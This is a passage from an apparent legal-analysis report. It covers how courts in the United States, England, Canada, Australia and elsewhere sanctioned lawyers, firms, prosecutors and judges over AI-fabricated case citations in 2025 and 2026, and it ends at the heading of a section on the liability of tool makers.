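Liu and colleagues tested the kind of tool that people who represent themselves are likely to use. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. The share of citations that were nonexistent or mismatched fell from around 25% in the earliest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have about an even chance of containing at least one error. Someone who checked only two or three of those citations could easily find no errors and stop checking.

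Checking all ten doesn't require a paid database. CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, publishes court opinions for free. The *Kruse* judges noted that people had won appeals in their court using free case law. Some libraries offer more resources. The plaintiff in *Evans v. Robertson* (2025) told the court that librarians at a Detroit law school had helped her on three days and that she had used Westlaw to verify her citations.

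Automated checkers are a weaker safeguard. Charlotin's checker, Pelaikan, would check three documents a month for free as of June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of planted errors, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Some of its failures came from gaps in free legal data. People without Westlaw face the same gaps, and may find nothing when they search CourtListener for a real but obscure decision.

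Someone representing themselves who can't tell whether a case is fake can leave it out. *Park* requires signers, at a minimum, to read the authorities and so confirm that they exist. People can leave out cases they can't read, so this is a fair demand even of someone with no money, as long as they know about it. They will sometimes have to leave out a good precedent that only subscribers can open.

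It is harder to expect people who represent themselves to know how later courts treated a case. In *Riverchase v. Goldwyn*, a Kansas appeal from January 2026, Charlotin records three invented cases and one real case that had since been overturned. Reading that decision would not have shown that it was overturned, and most services that reliably track such changes charge for it. A judge could reasonably treat the three inventions as a failure of inquiry and the fourth error as an ordinary mistake by someone without a lawyer. The Kansas court gave a warning for all four.

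## 2025 and 2026: law firms and courts as responsible institutions

People who file without a lawyer usually have nobody to catch an invented case, while lawyers in firms have colleagues and judges have clerks. In 2025 and 2026, fabricated citations still got past two or more people in law firms, a prosecutor's office and judges' chambers, and courts had to decide whether the organisation should be held responsible along with the signer. Rule 11 makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Judges have not applied it that strictly to firms, and courts have no such rule for themselves.

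### Two unread signatures in Wadsworth

The Wadsworth family sued Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over an allegedly defective hoverboard. In January 2025 their lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist.

Rudwin Ayala, of the national injury firm Morgan & Morgan, wrote the motions for his supervisor, T. Michael Morgan. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) describes how Ayala uploaded a draft to MX2.law, apparently the firm's own AI platform, and asked it for supporting cases. One prompt was "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He had never used AI this way before, and he did not check the results. Morgan's only contribution was to suggest one term to exclude. Taly Goody, the local lawyer who had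 sponsored Ayala and Morgan in the Wyoming court, had no role in the drafting. Apparently neither Morgan nor Goody got a copy before filing, but the motions carried all three lawyers' electronic signatures.

Walmart's lawyers raised the possibility on January 29 that AI had been used. The plaintiffs' lawyers seem not to have realised their mistake until Judge Kelly Rankin issued an order to show cause eight days later. They withdrew the motions the next day, soon admitted what had happened, and paid Walmart's legal fees for responding to the motions.

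Morgan and Goody said they had relied on Ayala's experience. Rankin found this understandable, at least in Morgan's case, but it did not help either of them, because a signer cannot delegate the duty of inquiry. Even a poor check might have made the decision closer, but they had made none, and he compared them to people who sign a contract without reading it. Reading the motions might have raised doubts, because the citations to the invented cases had no pinpoint pages and gave only a year, where a citation to a commercial database needs a full date.

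Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. In *Cohen*, David Schwartz was not fined. His client had supplied the invented cases, but Schwartz believed that an experienced lawyer had found them. The outcomes differed largely because the judge in *Cohen* had to find bad faith, while Rankin, relying on Tenth Circuit precedent, needed only to find the conduct unreasonable. Morgan and Goody also had a weaker excuse, since they had not read the filing that carried their names.

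Rankin then decided not to make the firms show cause. Morgan & Morgan had produced evidence that it trained staff not to use the software as Ayala did. After Rankin's first order, it also made users acknowledge a notice telling them to verify anything the software produced. Rankin thought a further sanction would be excessive because he would probably have ordered something similar himself. He spared Goody's firm because she had not worked on the motions and did not use AI.

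This is a generous reading of a rule that makes joint responsibility the default. Rankin noted that nobody had defined "exceptional circumstances", but he never said that training staff was exceptional, and for a firm with more than 1,000 lawyers it plainly isn't. He relied instead on the separate principle that a sanction should go no further than deterrence requires. He also did not discuss the firm's role in supplying the tool, which made it partly a vendor that could change the software as well as the training.

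The firm warned all its lawyers by email that using invented information in a court filing could get them fired, Reuters reported. Morgan's sanction had consequences beyond the $1,000 fine. In May 2026, a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there, citing the Wyoming sanction and finding that he had not shown he had learned from it, according to Calvert (2026) in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

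### A draft passed between two firms

Unlike the *Wadsworth* order ten weeks earlier, the order in *Lacey v. State Farm* required the law firms to pay rather than the individual lawyers. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling part of this insurance dispute as special master, a person the court appoints to manage a particular issue. He had to decide whether State Farm could withhold certain documents as privileged.

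Jacqueline Lacey had lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner traced how the false citations reached him. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used several AI tools to generate an outline, then sent it to K&L Gates without saying how he had made it. The lawyers there did not ask, and they put his research into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way.

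When Wilner emailed that he could not confirm two of the authorities, K&L Gates removed those two and resubmitted the brief the same day. The revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The covering email thanked him for catching the mistakes and called them inadvertent. Wilner learned about the use of AI only after he had formally ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. He thought the revised brief was perhaps the most serious part of the affair.

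Copeland knew about the AI but did not assemble the brief, and the lawyers who assembled it did not know about the AI. Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle" and found that the lawyers had "collectively" acted in a way tantamount to bad faith. He based this finding on the combination of the undisclosed use of AI, the missing check and the inadequate correction. That reasoning is open to question, because bad faith normally depends on someone's state of mind and he combined the failings of several people. He also needed an improper purpose, and the one he named was trying to influence his analysis of the dispute, which every brief tries to do.

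The case for making the firms pay is stronger than the case for finding bad faith. The failure happened in the handover between them, and either firm could have prevented it by asking one question or looking up 27 citations. Wilner made them jointly liable for $31,100, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either. This matters because individual lawyers in *ByoPlanet* and *Couvrette* were later accused of not paying what they owed, and a large firm can hardly claim to be unable to pay.

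Most of the money, $26,100, covered Wilner's own fees for dealing with the false citations. State Farm had already paid those fees. Wilner added only $5,000 towards the nearly $25,000 that State Farm's lawyers had spent on their brief and the hearing. Lacey owed nothing, and Wilner accepted that she was "clearly not at fault", but she still lost her attempt to get the documents.

Wilner had nearly put the invented authorities in an order himself. The brief had persuaded him, or at least interested him, and he went to read the cases because he wanted to know more.

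### When the firm answers

So far, a firm's best protection against sanctions has been proof that it had prohibited its lawyers' conduct. Morgan & Morgan had that proof, as did Butler Snow in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where Judge Manasco sanctioned three lawyers but not the firm, whose policy one of them had ignored. The small firm in *Mata* had no comparable proof and shared the penalty with its lawyers. *Lacey* fits this pattern less well because Wilner did not discuss either firm's policies and focused on what their lawyers had failed to do.

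A written policy is weak evidence that a firm took care. Morgan & Morgan and Butler Snow both had the right instruction, but neither had anything that stopped an unchecked draft from reaching the court. In *Wadsworth*, nobody even sent the other two signers a copy. If judges excuse firms that have policies, every firm has a reason to write one, but making firms share the penalty anyway would also give them a reason to find out whether the policy works.

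In some newer orders, judges try to change how firms work internally. In the *Billups* case in December 2025, a federal court in northern Mississippi sanctioned both the lawyers and their firm and ordered an internal audit of filings, according to the blog *AI sanction cases archive* (2025). In January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney in Philadelphia punished two lawyers over at least eight invented citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a legal services nonprofit, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson" for others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

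In May 2026, Judge Stacey Neumann issued a milder order in *Fuller v. Hyde School*, a continuing suit over alleged abuse and forced labour at a Maine boarding school. She told the plaintiff's lawyer, Kelly Guagenty, to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Guagenty paid no fine and stayed in the case.

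An audit is the most demanding of these measures for a firm, because it can reveal false citations that are already before other judges. New procedures protect only later filings, and they are hard for a court to supervise. Guagenty could prove that she attended a course by submitting a certificate, but a judge would learn whether her procedures work mostly from any later false citations.

Courts have been less consistent about local counsel such as Goody, who often sign papers somebody else wrote. The court fined her $1,000 over motions she apparently never received, while Timothy Murphy owed more than $14,000 in *Couvrette*. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities but sanctioned only two of them. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute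 but accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

All three courts expected something of the local lawyer and disagreed mainly about how severe the sanction should be. Receiving a draft late is only a slightly better excuse than never receiving one. Rankin's advice that lawyers should not sign without having made a reasonable inquiry applies just as well an hour before a deadline.

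### Which firms get caught

Lawsuits involving K&L Gates or Morgan & Morgan attract attention but are unusual. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, with orders dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. In each case, the court or an opponent suspected or showed that a lawyer's errors came from AI. She looked up the size of each of the 129 firms that courts had faulted, a count that includes two government offices.

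| Lawyers at the firm | Firms in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 700 | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

These figures do not show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to cite a fake case than one in a large firm. That comparison would require knowing how many lawyers work in firms of each size and how many briefs they file, and Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices. She sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, or correct them before a judge writes about them. Still, her explanation is plausible: lawyers in small practices have heavy caseloads and little support, and a cheap tool that promises to save time must be very tempting.

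The table also shows that half the sample involves lawyers who practise alone, which limits what firm liability can achieve. A fine on the firm then falls on the person who signed the filing, and there is no supervisor or second reader for the court to push to do better. An order to create procedures may still help these lawyers, but it amounts to telling them to check their own work.

The sample provides some evidence that better tools don't keep lawyers safe from this mistake. The lawyer's tool is known in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, but paid AI products from Westlaw appeared in six and paid LexisNexis products in three. Five lawyers turned up in more than one case, including a family lawyer who was called out in four cases within 30 days.

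Larger firms have kept making the same mistake since her count. Calvert recounts that in April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in New York, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with fabricated citations.

### A prosecutor's draft becomes a court's order

When Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's database in October 2025, she found no American cases in its category for prosecutors. Seven months later, Georgia's highest court suspended a prosecutor from practising before it after her fabricated citations ended up in a judge's order.

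Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and two other crimes, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request and used AI to draft her briefs and the proposed order denying it. Lawyers commonly draft orders that judges then edit or sign, and the judge issued this one in September 2025. Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, wrote for the Georgia Supreme Court that the order had nine citations to cases that either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

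At oral argument in March 2026, the justices asked Leslie whether those citations had been in her draft. She said she did not believe so, and that the order had been revised. Nine days later she admitted she had used AI for the briefs and the draft order and had not verified the citations. She also identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief on appeal.

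In May the court barred Leslie from practising before it for six months and ordered her to complete 12 extra hours of legal training. It also admonished the District Attorney's office, though two justices objected to the admonishment. According to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026), the District Attorney, Tasha Mosley, had apologised, promised new AI policies and disciplined Leslie, including by suspending her and filing a grievance with the state bar. Justice LaGrua thought that was enough, because the head of an office has to be able to trust her staff. The majority answered that Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf.

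The dissent's argument is close to the one that saved Morgan & Morgan from a sanction in Wyoming. One difference is that Morgan & Morgan could show training from before the error, whereas Mosley's letter, written after the error, promised to expand the office's policies to cover AI. An admonition also allowed the majority to hold the office responsible without taking money from the public budget.

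The court set aside the trial judge's order and sent the case back for a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. It urged other trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, since AI might have written them. It did not criticise the judge directly, though a footnote left the state's judicial conduct commission free to act. The justices did not decide Payne's appeal, writing that the false citations had "sidetracked" them from it.

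Like Morgan and Goody, the judge had signed a draft that someone else wrote and that contained invented cases. Morgan paid a fine for signing a motion about evidence in a hoverboard case, and the fine later kept him from appearing in another state. The judge received only instructions for the next draft, although the signed order had kept a murder conviction in place.

The problem extends beyond state prosecutors. In July 2026, a federal judge rebuked a filing by Todd Blanche, the acting US Attorney General, for citing a case that did not exist. The judge said AI had probably created the filing and did not rule out later sanctions, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026).

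### Errors from inside the judge's chambers

The false citations in *Payne* came from outside the court, but in 2025 two federal judges issued orders containing errors that originated with their own staff.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities case. He later said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without authorisation and that the draft had gone out by mistake, according to Particle News' *Judges acknowledge AI driven errors in court orders after Grassley inquiry*.

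On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked Mississippi House Bill 1193, a law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It also quoted phrases that were not in the law and relied on declarations from four people who, the appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist". *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists some of the supposed plaintiffs, including the Mississippi Library Association.

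The state's lawyers, who knew the opposing parties and the law, pointed out the errors within two days. The corrected order still contained an error that was harder to spot. It cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month.

Wingate's court replaced the order without explanation and backdated the new version to July 20. It removed the original from the public docket, refused the state's request to put it back, and called the mistakes "clerical". Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeals judges had the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

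Both judges explained what had happened in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that someone had put an early draft on the docket by mistake. Both judges said their orders had skipped the usual review in chambers (Reuters, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025).

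Neals adopted a written ban on clerks and interns using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The printed copies look like the more useful safeguard. A clerk who had to print *Cousins* from a legal database would not have found it, whereas a ban alone might not have stopped an intern who was already using ChatGPT without permission.

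The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the federal courts had sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on July 31, eleven days after Wingate's order. The guidance recommends verifying everything AI produces and warns against leaving decisions to it. It holds users, and those who approve the use, accountable for the work. It asks them only to consider whether to disclose that they used AI, although many of the judges who received it already required disclosure from lawyers.

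### What judges face, and what lawyers face

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit took the Mississippi case away from Wingate and vacated his injunction against the law. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job" and the errors "extraordinarily grave". Appeals courts rarely reassign a case, so this was a serious rebuke to a judge with 41 years on the bench. But the court imposed no sanction, as Robinson points out, and the fabrications were not its only reason for acting. The injunction came after the order with the invented plaintiffs, and the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The third judge on the panel joined only the paragraph that announced the result.

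Rule 11 does not allow anyone to fine a judge, and there are good reasons to be wary of changing that. Federal judges keep their posts and salaries unless Congress removes them, so that they can rule against powerful people without fear. If a higher court could fine them for careless rulings, it could also use that power to threaten them over unpopular ones. A higher court can instead undo a careless ruling or send the case to another judge.

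These remedies burden the parties. Payne has to wait for another ruling. The Mississippi teachers and students who challenged House Bill 1193 lost their injunction, and the state can enforce the law while they start again before a new judge. Clients such as Lacey also suffer when their lawyers cite fake cases, but they can at least choose another lawyer and perhaps sue the first one. Parties can't choose their judge, and judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings.

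The difference between the candour courts expect from lawyers and the candour they expect from themselves is harder to defend. The Ninth Circuit held in *Lnu v. Blanche* that a lawyer who replaces a fake case with a real one must say that the first was a hallucination. Wingate's court replaced a whole order, gave no reason and resisted putting the original back on the record. The reason came out three months later, in answer to a senator. Judicial independence does not require a court to act this way. A judge could explain in a note attached to the corrected order what was wrong and how it happened, so that the parties would know which other parts to check.

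Wingate's account, in which a junior member of staff used AI and a draft missed its usual review, also resembles the explanation firms give when they ask a court not to sanction them. A court can treat that explanation as a reason to punish the lawyers but not the firm. It is a weaker defense for a judge, who supervises the clerk, decides how drafts are reviewed, and signs the order.

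## 2023 to 2026: how courts outside the United States responded

Invented cases reached courts outside the United States in the same year as *Mata*. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) describes a 2023 British tax appeal in which a Mrs Harber gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions that supported her, none of which existed. She said that "a friend in a solicitor's office" had supplied them. When the tribunal asked whether they came from a system like ChatGPT, she said it was possible but couldn't see that it made any difference.

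Courts outside the United States, where Rule 11 does not apply, used the powers available under their own procedural rules. English courts relied mainly on costs orders and professional regulators, Canada's Federal Court required filers to declare their use of AI, and New South Wales banned AI from witness evidence.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

In June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, and a colleague decided two cases. Other judges had referred the lawyers in both cases under the Hamid jurisdiction, the High Court's inherent power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe it.

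Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed a decision that he had no priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, hired Sarah Forey, a pupil (a barrister in training), to act for him. Her written grounds cited five cases that do not exist. The reference for one, *El Gendi*, belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, but the Act says only that it "may".

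The council's solicitor asked about the cases in February 2025 and then told the law centre that they did not exist. In a draft reply, Forey called the false citations "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. Victor Amadigwe, a solicitor and the law centre's chief executive, approved the reply after having "I" changed to "we". In April Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The combined £4,000 was close to the penalty in *Mata*, but it went to the opposing party instead of the court.

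Forey denied using AI for her research. Shortly before the June ruling, she added that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp saw two possibilities, either of which would be contempt of court. Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement. This omits a third possibility, consistent with Forey's suggestion, that she carelessly copied a search summary and believed her denial was true. Sharp noted that nobody had produced evidence for this and that Forey's lawyers had not directly argued it.

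The gap matters less because Sharp was not deciding whether Forey was guilty. An English court considering contempt proceedings first asks whether someone may have committed contempt, then whether proceedings are worth bringing. A finding of guilt requires proof to the criminal standard that the person knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true; negligence is not enough. Sharp held that Forey's conduct met the initial threshold but decided not to proceed. Forey was very junior, a regulator was already going to investigate her, and the court could not examine whether others had failed to train and supervise her in a contempt case against her alone. Sharp added that the decision not to proceed was "not a precedent".

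In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, the client, Hamad Al-Haroun, did the legal research for his own £89.4 million claim, using public AI tools among other sources. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, put the authorities in his own witness statement without checking them. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to nonexistent cases, and many of the rest did not support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers. Sharp took this as a sign that Hussain had not meant to deceive anyone, since such an attempt "was always going to fail".

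Hussain's conduct therefore did not meet the threshold for contempt, but Sharp referred him and his firm to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. She found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for legal research. Sharp considers a referral likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court, so David Schwartz, who escaped sanction in *Cohen* after filing cases his client had supplied, would probably have been referred in England.

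### From admonition to prison

The responses Sharp listed include public admonition, costs orders, striking out the case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. Contempt carries up to two years in prison. Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life. In an earlier case that did not involve AI, an English barrister received 12 months in prison for arranging for another person to put a fake authority before a court.

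The choice depends on factors that American judges would recognise, including how the false material came before the court, whether the lawyer gave a prompt and truthful explanation, and the burden on everyone else. Sharp was firmer about the minimum, saying that admonition alone would rarely be sufficient. She was responding to lawyers who had suggested that public criticism was punishment enough, much as counsel argued in *Mata*.

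The wasted costs order is probably the most useful of these tools for dealing with ordinary carelessness. It lets a judge make a lawyer pay unnecessary costs that the lawyer caused by acting "improperly, unreasonably or negligently", so nobody has to prove bad faith. The money compensates the opponent.

Referral is less predictable, because someone other than the judge then decides what happens, and judges don't always refer. In April 2025 a county court judge found more nonexistent cases in papers that Forey had written for another client, but accepted assurances from her and the head of her chambers instead of contacting the regulator. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reports that a foreign lawyer registered in England lost the right to practise there after using misleading AI-generated citations in his own disciplinary case. Dino (2026),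 in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, writes that the tribunal cited his repeated failure to verify them. He was already facing other allegations, so his case doesn't show what penalty the citations alone would have brought.

English courts treat people who represent themselves differently from lawyers, mainly because no regulator oversees such people. In *Olsen*, also from 2025, a judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings over a fake case summary, because he doubted that any judge could be sure the self-represented appellants knew it was fake. In *Bandla*, a former solicitor cited 25 nonexistent cases while appealing against being struck off, and never withdrew them. The judge threw out his grounds of appeal as an abuse of process.

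Sharp also addressed people who had not signed any court documents. Regulators and the Bar Council had been warning about AI since late 2023, and she concluded that guidance alone was not working. She called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures", and said that courts would ask at future Hamid hearings whether they had done so. This goes further than the American decisions that excused a firm because it had a written policy, since a managing partner in England can expect to be asked what the firm did to make lawyers follow the policy. Amadigwe had not known that the cases were fake, but Sharp referred him to his regulator over his response to the local council's letters and his choice of such an inexperienced barrister.

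### England decides against a general declaration

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, agreed in January 2025 to examine whether lawyers needed new rules on AI, according to its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. It consulted in February 2026 and published its final report that October.

The report rejected the approach of many American standing orders. Lawyers would not have to declare their use of AI in pleadings or written arguments, name the tool, or ask permission. They would remain responsible for accuracy under their existing professional duties. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction that would bring together the existing duties and sanctions. A practice direction is a set of instructions that supplements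 the court rules.

Evidence is the exception, because a witness who describes what happened would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Experts could use AI for the substance of a report but would have to disclose enough for the other side to test it.

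Courts have good reason to treat evidence differently from citations. A judge can check whether a citation is real without knowing who or what wrote it, but can't look up a witness's memory. If a chatbot has turned "I think the car was moving fast" into a confident account of speeding, the finished statement may show no trace of the change, and the only protection is a rule about how people prepare statements.

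The word "influenced" is likely to cause trouble. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* worry that it could cover routine preparation and research. The council's interim report had exempted tasks such as transcription and spell checking, but that does not settle whether a witness may read an AI summary of old emails before giving a statement.

These are still recommendations, and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules has to turn them into a practice direction. Judges can act before it does so. In November 2026, one judge instructed expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026).

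The working group's remit did not cover people without lawyers, so the group asked the council and the rule committee to consider guidance for them urgently. Their exclusion leaves a large gap in a scheme built on professional responsibility. Carolino (2026) confirms in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the scheme starts with lawyers and their regulators, and neither can do much about someone like Mrs Harber.

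### Canada's count

Canada has an unusually careful national count of citations to nonexistent cases. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published decisions for the language judges use when they cannot verify an authority. He found 111 decisions, dated from January 1, 2024 to March 10, 2026, in which 42 courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases.

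| Period | Decisions flagging fictitious cases |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025 | 80 |
| January 1 to March 10, 2026 | 24 |

At the early 2026 rate, the year would end with about 125 decisions. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who now builds a citation checker, has a commercial interest in the problem, but his figures are more likely too low than too high. In 54 of the decisions the judge did not identify the fake citations, and no search can find fake citations that everybody missed. Some of the rise from 7 to 80 could reflect better detection, because judges who have read about invented cases look for them more often and may be more willing to mention them in a ruling.

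The count also includes 29 decisions in which courts did not establish whether AI was responsible for the errors. In the other 82, courts found or presumed that it was.

Self-represented litigants filed the fictitious cases in 87 of the 111 decisions, or 78%, compared with about 60% of the American entries in Charlotin's database. The Canadian study includes many administrative tribunals, where people probably appear without a lawyer more often, so the difference is weak evidence of how careful Canadians are.

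### The declaration that almost nobody made

Canada's Federal Court began requiring declarations of AI use in late 2023. Under its updated notice of May 2024, the declaration must appear in the first paragraph of any filing with AI-generated content. According to Mondaq's *Updated Federal Court notice on the use of AI generated content*, the rule exempts software that can't create new content, such as voice recognition. The court promised that a declaration would not count against a filing.

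Hardly anyone complied with the requirement to declare AI use. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Nobody knows how many should have, but if 1% of the filings contained AI-generated text, about 280 declarations were due. Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, reports that Crampton later said more than half the room raised their hands when speakers at legal conferences asked who was using AI.

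In *Hussein v Canada*, Moore (2025) ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally. This was the court's first such order over undeclared AI, and it did little to change the incentives. The lawyer had cited several nonexistent cases from a service called Visto.ai without checking them, and he admitted using AI only after the court had issued four directions. In setting the amount, Moore took into account that he had apologised and had not charged his clients. Moore also did not want the government to benefit, because its lawyers had ignored the same four directions and should have told the court about the fake cases if they had noticed them.

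Moore wrote that "the real issue" was the lawyer's failure to declare that he had used AI, since a declaration warns the court and the other side to check. This emphasis is odd, because a declaration would have left the invented cases in the filing and passed the checking to the government's lawyers, who did not even answer the judge. Her earlier order in the case stated the duty better. According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, it required a human to verify the output as well as declare it.

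Two weeks later, a judge removed Munchang Choi's motion papers from the file and ordered him to pay $500, five times the earlier amount, as Schofield (2025) reports in *Federal Court judge strikes SRL’s submission in employment dispute*. Choi, who had no lawyer and was in a dispute with his former employer, had relied partly on a decision that AI had made up. The Federal Court noted that he already knew about the declaration rule from an earlier case and still had not complied, which partly explains the larger amount. That October, Crampton threatened lawyers with larger costs orders and contempt proceedings.

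Ontario instead requires a lawyer who files a written argument to certify that the signer is "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority" in it, whether or not anyone used AI. Macintosh Zheng objects that self-represented people who don't know that AI invents cases will sign such a statement in good faith. That is true, but a certificate at least alerts them that they need to check authenticity, unlike a form that covers only AI use.

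### Australia: a ban for evidence, supervision for a solicitor

The Supreme Court of New South Wales distinguishes between argument and evidence as the English courts do, but more strictly. Its practice note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025, bars the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, and each document must state that AI was not used for that purpose. Experts need the court's permission before drafting a report with AI. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions, but they must verify that every citation exists, and they can't leave that check to another AI tool.

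The ban would not have stopped most of the filings described here, since lawyers usually put invented cases in arguments. The verification requirement covers those filings, and it resembles what American judges already read into Rule 11.

In neighbouring Victoria, a regulator imposed the most significant penalty. In 2024, a solicitor gave a family court judge a list of authorities produced by AI in his legal software. Neither the judge nor her staff could find the authorities, and she referred him to the Victorian Legal Services Board. In August 2025, the board took away his right to run his own practice or handle clients' trust money and required him to work under supervision for two years. Unlike a fine, supervision allows another lawyer to catch any further mistakes, which suits a sole practitioner who would otherwise have nobody to check his work.

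### Courts where precedent matters less

In civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, judges start from a written code, and earlier decisions generally bind them less than they bind judges in England or the United States. An invented case may therefore do less damage to the law, but the court and the opposing party still have to look for it.

Charlotin records a Dutch appeal from November 2025 in which a lawyer cited rulings that were nonexistent or irrelevant. The court in Gelderland refused to rely on them and dismissed the appeal, but no separate penalty is recorded. That month a German court in Darmstadt reduced an expert's fee to zero over apparently AI-generated material. Withholding payment suits a case where the expert did not properly do the work, but a court can do so only when it controls the fee. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order because a judge had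 used false quotations.

In Quebec, where private law follows the civil-law tradition, a judge imposed a fine 50 times what the lawyer in *Hussein* paid. The judge fined Jean Laprade $5,000 in October 2025 for citing expert quotations and case law that did not exist, according to Maratta (2025), in *Quebec judge fines man $5,000 for improper use of artificial intelligence*.

### Different tools, the same person responsible

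The number of invented cases predicts the response even less well across borders than within the United States. According to Charlotin, a lawyer in Qatar who cited two was found in contempt and ordered to apologize, and the judgment was published. Forey cited five and avoided contempt proceedings. An Israeli lawyer who cited one had to correct the filings and pay 4,000 shekels in costs. Much depends on which sanctions are readily available to the court. English judges can refer a lawyer to an established regulator, while a judge who can only award costs has to set an amount that fits the misconduct.

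None of these courts let the person who filed shift responsibility to the AI or to whoever had used it. *Al-Haroun* is the clearest example, because the client admitted producing the false citations and tried to take all the blame. Sharp accepted his apology but still referred his solicitor. Filing here means vouching for a document's contents, which someone else may send. Sharp found no fault in the law centre's paralegal, who had emailed Forey's reply on her supervisor's instructions.

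The courts did not reach this agreement independently, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Sharp summarised *Mata* in an appendix, and a British Columbia judge had cited it in 2024, according to Law360's *Federal Court provides guidance on use of AI in court proceedings*. The principle is also much older than chatbots. Sharp compared a lawyer who relies on AI to one who relies on a trainee, and lawyers have always answered for their trainees' work. The comparison is less exact for a commercial legal research product. Moore named Visto.ai as the source of the false cases in *Hussein*, but only the lawyer had to pay.

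## 2024 to 2026: whether the makers of the tools can be held liable

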